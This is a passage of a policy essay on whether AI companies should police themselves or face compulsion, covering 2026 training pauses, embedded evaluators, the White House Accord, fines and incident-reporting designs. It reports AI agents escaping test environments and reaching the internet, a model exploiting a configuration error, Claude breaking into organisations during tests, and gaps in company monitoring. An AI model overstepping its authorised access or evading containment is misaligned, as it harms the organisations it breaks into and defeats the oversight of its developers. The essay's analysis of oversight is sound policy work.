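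That would be a major decision to leave to an agency. Open weights let universities and small companies study and adapt models without a developer's permission, and let a hospital keep its patients' data on its own computers. But they can't be recalled if a model is later found to be dangerous. Lieu's argument for urgency is based on break-ins by closed models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), so Congress could reasonably begin with closed models. Congress should still decide for itself whether developers may publish the weights of the most capable systems, and it would have to decide before they do.

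Once others have copies of a model, governments can act only against the people and companies that run them. They could order a cloud company to stop hosting a model, and the British amendment would let ministers shut down a data centre. They can also restrict who uses a model. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House in October, would ban Chinese open-weight models from US government devices, but a private company could still run them on its own computers.

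## Should AI companies police themselves or be compelled?

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work in 2026 without a shutdown order, and OpenAI held back a model it had planned to release. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". He has a point, because the companies acted faster than any court. But each company also decided when to start again, and outsiders could rarely check whether the danger had passed.

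| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | Who outside could check it | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February | Fear of falling behind competitors | Anyone, since the policy is public | Anthropic |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | The Hugging Face attack and signs that a new model was a dangerous hacker | Two evaluators saw part of the monitoring system | OpenAI |
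| Anthropic halts some tests, August | Apparently Claude's break-ins during tests | Nobody, as far as is known | Anthropic |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September | A research model reached the internet | Nobody, as far as is known | OpenAI |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in internal tests | Nobody, as far as is known | OpenAI |
| Both companies promise to admit evaluators, September | Growing alarm about AI risks | The evaluators, within agreed limits | Each company, subject to its contracts |
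| Six companies sign the White House Accord, September | The same alarm, and pressure for regulation | Auditors whom the companies choose | Each company |

### Pauses that the companies chose

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in any research job that could execute code or reach the internet, then let the jobs resume one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned training run, partly because it had concluded on 7 August that a model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules.

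OpenAI used the time to tighten its containment. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing needed to run it. A regulator who had never seen the system could hardly have designed these changes in a month. But OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools.

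OpenAI paused training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company sent teams of AI agents to attack its defences, and some escaped their test environments and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. It announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

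On 28 September, Florida asked a judge to halt OpenAI's development of new models. Training restarted three days later, but for the next three weeks anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought it was still paused.

OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Routes that are harder to exploit may still exist. Resuming training may still have been reasonable, since no defence is perfect, but OpenAI alone decided how much risk was acceptable. OpenAI also says it will slow or stop work on systems "we find ourselves unable to sufficiently safeguard", but this promise takes effect only if the company itself concludes that it can't safeguard a system well enough.

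OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of restraint. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. No federal law required OpenAI to get approval to release it, and the company gave up early sales before any customer was harmed. But shelving a release does not restrict internal work, where most of the year's break-ins began.

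Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed Claude's break-ins at three organisations.

In February, however, Anthropic had weakened its main promise to pause development. Its earlier safety policy committed it to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version no longer requires a pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Nobody outside the company could hold it to the old version. The FTC might treat a broken safety promise as deception, but a company that openly withdraws its promise before breaking it has probably not deceived anyone.

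### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development and promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that trade secrets would reach their rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

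The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October were better than those early demands. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Newer evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

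Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so outsiders should examine it and publish their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much readers then have to take on trust. METR studied how far AI was speeding up AI research at the company and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

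METR could at least tell readers about the redactions. It had less freedom over the summer, when it and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to a pilot review at OpenAI. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. The evaluators had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

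OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as evaluators on 16 November, the day California sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can get access to unreleased models, source code and training data, depending on the evaluation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the programme gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

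Apollo, which is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, has agreed to publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could keep an important fact out of a report. For instance, if an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning, there might be no document to prove it.

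Employees may also hesitate to talk. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

Another weakness is that the companies choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that firms working inside an AI developer should have no other significant business with it.

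### What the six companies signed

Six companies promised four layers of protection in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the one-page agreement of 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists the layers as internal controls on models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The controls should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

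This would have been a useful promise before July, and it applies to training as well as to products. But the government does not appoint the auditor or set a common testing method. A company could hire a lenient auditor, and the public could not easily compare the result with a stricter audit elsewhere.

The Accord's signatories met the president's AI task force on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January to review compliance. No penalty for missing a date has been reported. The task force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due at about the same time, 120 days after the president announced the group, according to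 Crowell & Moring.

Even the Accord's signatories agreed that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### Who wants compulsion

The Trump administration prefers to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, as the vice president said when the White House unveiled the Accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). It opposes binding rules that could hinder innovation while the United States competes with China, The Straits Times reports. But in June it took two of Anthropic's models offline, so it evidently accepts compulsion when it sees a threat to national security.

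James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, wants OpenAI to get outside approval before it develops another model. Some of his fellow Republicans disagree. A proposed AI bill of rights passed the Florida Senate this year but died in the House, where the speaker said regulation was better left to the federal government. Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, warned against "legislating from the hip" before people understand what the technology is doing to society, Hindustan Times reported.

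Ted Lieu, who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, takes a position between Trump's and Uthmeier's. He would let companies build models as they like but require a way to shut them down if a serious flaw appears, which he compares to crash-testing cars, according to his office. The comparison works better for a finished product than for an agent that breaks into someone else's computer while it is being tested.

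Some AI companies have themselves asked for laws. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported, and Anthropic argued after the June directive for a statutory process for blocking unsafe models. Both have something to gain, because one federal law could replace a variety of state laws, and rules that a rich company already follows may be expensive for a smaller rival. That is a reason for Congress to read their proposals carefully, but not a reason to reject them.

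### How good are the arguments?

The companies' best argument is that they know their systems better than any official does. OpenAI's engineers could find and fix flaws during an 11-day pause because they already understood the network and had models they could use to attack it. But in a three-week review, two visiting researchers found weaknesses in monitoring that OpenAI had built itself. Knowing a system well helps engineers repair it, but that doesn't mean they should also decide whether the repair is good enough, especially if they have been working towards a deadline for months.

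A developer also profits from carrying on. The events of 2026 suggest that companies will sometimes give up money for safety. OpenAI, for example, accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. But the pauses were short and mostly came after something had gone wrong. A company may sincerely want to be safe and still be too quick to believe that it is, because that belief allows it to continue its work.

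Officials often lack the expertise to judge these systems, and compelling companies would not change that. The US aviation regulator dealt with a similar shortage by letting Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the company's planes. Boeing staff misled the regulator about flight-control software on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The regulator then grounded the plane for 20 months. It had relied too heavily on Boeing's knowledge, but it had the authority to keep the planes grounded until it was satisfied with the repair.

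Governments can also hire experts, as Britain did for its AI Security Institute. Checking whether a test environment is sealed takes relatively little expertise. Deciding whether a model's training has made it likely to deceive people is much harder, so a regulator will need help from evaluators and probably from the developer.

The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 shows the danger of abuse, as one department penalised the company for keeping safeguards and another for having weak ones. Elected officials also have their own incentives. Uthmeier's election campaign, for example, advertised his lawsuits against technology companies. These are strong reasons to require published criteria, an expiry date for emergency orders and quick access to a judge, but weaker reasons to deny the government any such power, because the June directive shows that officials without a suitable law may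 use an unsuitable one.

A company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic relied on this concern when it changed its policy in February. The concern is one of the best arguments for compulsion, since a law can make all companies stop at once, though companies often present it as a reason for governments to leave them alone. A private agreement to pause would be legally risky, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce.

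A national law wouldn't bind developers in China, and some Chinese open-weight models are quickly catching up with American ones. That is a serious objection to stopping all development for a year, but a much weaker one to requiring a company to seal its test environment, which might delay its work by a few weeks.

### Would a fine work?

Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's revenue was running at almost $70 billion a year, or about $190 million a day. The maximum fine under the AI Kill Switch Act for violating an emergency order, $20 million a day, would be roughly a tenth of that.

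If the government ordered OpenAI to shut down all its models, the company would lose its revenue but save the cost of running them. If running costs were half of revenue, a figure chosen only for illustration, obeying would cost about $95 million a day, nearly five times the fine. A company that cared only about money and expected nothing worse than the fine would keep the models running.

If a less popular model brought in less than $20 million a day, or about $7.3 billion a year, however, defiance would cost more than the model earned. An unreleased model earns nothing yet, but developers run dangerous tests because they expect a better model to be worth a great deal later. OpenAI and Anthropic are both seeking trillion-dollar valuations, according to Reuters. If ignoring an order protected even 1% of a trillion-dollar valuation, it would be worth $10 billion, as much as 500 days of fines.

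A fine also deters less if the company might escape it. If inspectors had a one-in-five chance of discovering a secret test, a $20 million fine would have an expected cost of only $4 million. Raising that chance to four in five would have the same effect as quadrupling the fine, and legislators may find it easier to agree on inspections than on enormous penalties.

At OpenAI's reported revenue rate, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $2.1 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. American fines would take 105 days to reach that amount. But the EU calculates the maximum from the previous financial year's turnover, so if a company's revenue had tripled since then, the maximum would be only 1% of its current revenue.

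These sums are less discouraging than they look, because a court could also issue an injunction against a company that defied a shutdown order. The judge could then keep raising the penalty for contempt until the company obeyed. A company might choose to pay a fixed fine and carry on, but a penalty that keeps rising would make refusal pointless.

Personal liability changes the incentives of the people who make the decisions. When a company pays a fine, its shareholders bear the cost, and the executive who took the risk may still receive a bonus for releasing the model on time. The threat of prison puts the executive personally at risk. Legislators should reserve it for people who deliberately defy an order or lie about it, because engineers who faced prison for honest mistakes might refuse to work on safety.

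Losing a licence is different again because the cost grows with the business. A company making $190 million a day would lose that much each day, and one ten times larger would lose ten times as much, without Congress having to update a figure. But hospitals and other customers would suffer too, so officials may be reluctant to revoke the licence of a company that many people depend on.

### Making it safe to report

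Heavy fines, like criminal charges, could lead companies to hide break-ins. Suppose a developer faces a $10 million fine for a break-in by its agent, and there is a one-in-five chance that anyone else will discover it. Reporting the break-in would cost the company $10 million, while staying silent would carry an expected fine of only $2 million. The penalty for being caught after hiding the break-in would have to exceed $50 million for reporting to be cheaper. If companies that reported promptly were forgiven the original fine, a much smaller penalty for hiding a break-in would be enough.

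Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood when it was safe to descend and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The next year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty even if it finds out some other way. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents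 or deliberate violations.

The system has received more than two million reports, which shows that people will report their mistakes under the right conditions. It is unclear how many crashes the reports prevented, because flying also became safer for many other reasons.

An AI reporting law could borrow several of these rules. The waiver doesn't cover a pilot whom the FAA has found to have broken its rules in the previous five years. A similar limit would prevent a developer whose agents escape repeatedly from being forgiven each time. The law could also have developers report first to a body that investigates incidents but doesn't punish developers for them, and let that body warn other developers about the fault. The AI Incident Reporting Act would protect companies that report, but they would report to the Commerce Department, which already has the power to restrict their exports.

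Aviation's reporting system protects individual pilots, mechanics and controllers, who often know about a problem before their employer admits it. AI incident reports, by contrast, mostly come from the company, after its lawyers have read them. Engineers need a confidential way to report, particularly if they believe they could lose their jobs for speaking to an evaluator. California's SB 53 protects some employees who warn about catastrophic risks, but it may not protect those who report a less serious break-in.

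Victims also need to know quickly. Even if a developer is forgiven a fine, it should have to tell a hospital that an agent has been in the hospital's computers, and the hospital should still be able to claim compensation for the damage.

### Audits and licences

The rules for financial auditors could be a model for making the evaluators more independent. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. In response, Congress barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors. A similar law for AI would make it difficult for Accenture to evaluate Anthropic while running a joint business with it.

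A mandatory audit could also ease the dispute over trade secrets. The evaluator could give the regulator the full report and publish a shorter version that keeps confidential details from the developer's rivals. Under this arrangement, Anthropic's redactions would have kept METR's evidence from the public but not from the officials who might need to act on it. The regulator would have to protect the full reports, since hackers and foreign governments would want to steal them.

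Licensing would let officials stop a danger that an audit can only reveal. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Altman himself suggested an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable AI systems. The main advantage is that a company would have to show that its work was safe before starting it. The main risk is that the agency would approve large companies it knew well and keep out newcomers, or would take so long to review each model that the agency's tests were out of date.

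A narrower licence could cover dangerous tests rather than every new model. American laboratories must already register with the government before they work with certain deadly germs and toxins, and inspectors check their containment. In 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspended this work at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, partly because of problems with how it decontaminated waste water. Officials reported no infections outside the laboratory, and they could suspend the work without waiting for one. The laboratory resumed some of the work that November and all of it the following spring, after making repairs.

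A permit for hacking tests could work much the same way. A developer would have to show inspectors that the test environment had no route to the internet, and report any escape. If it failed to fix the cause, it would lose the permit, but it could still sell its existing models and do other research. Such a permit would have covered the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, but not the agent that got into the Medicare portal, because that agent was only supposed to be researching medical spending.
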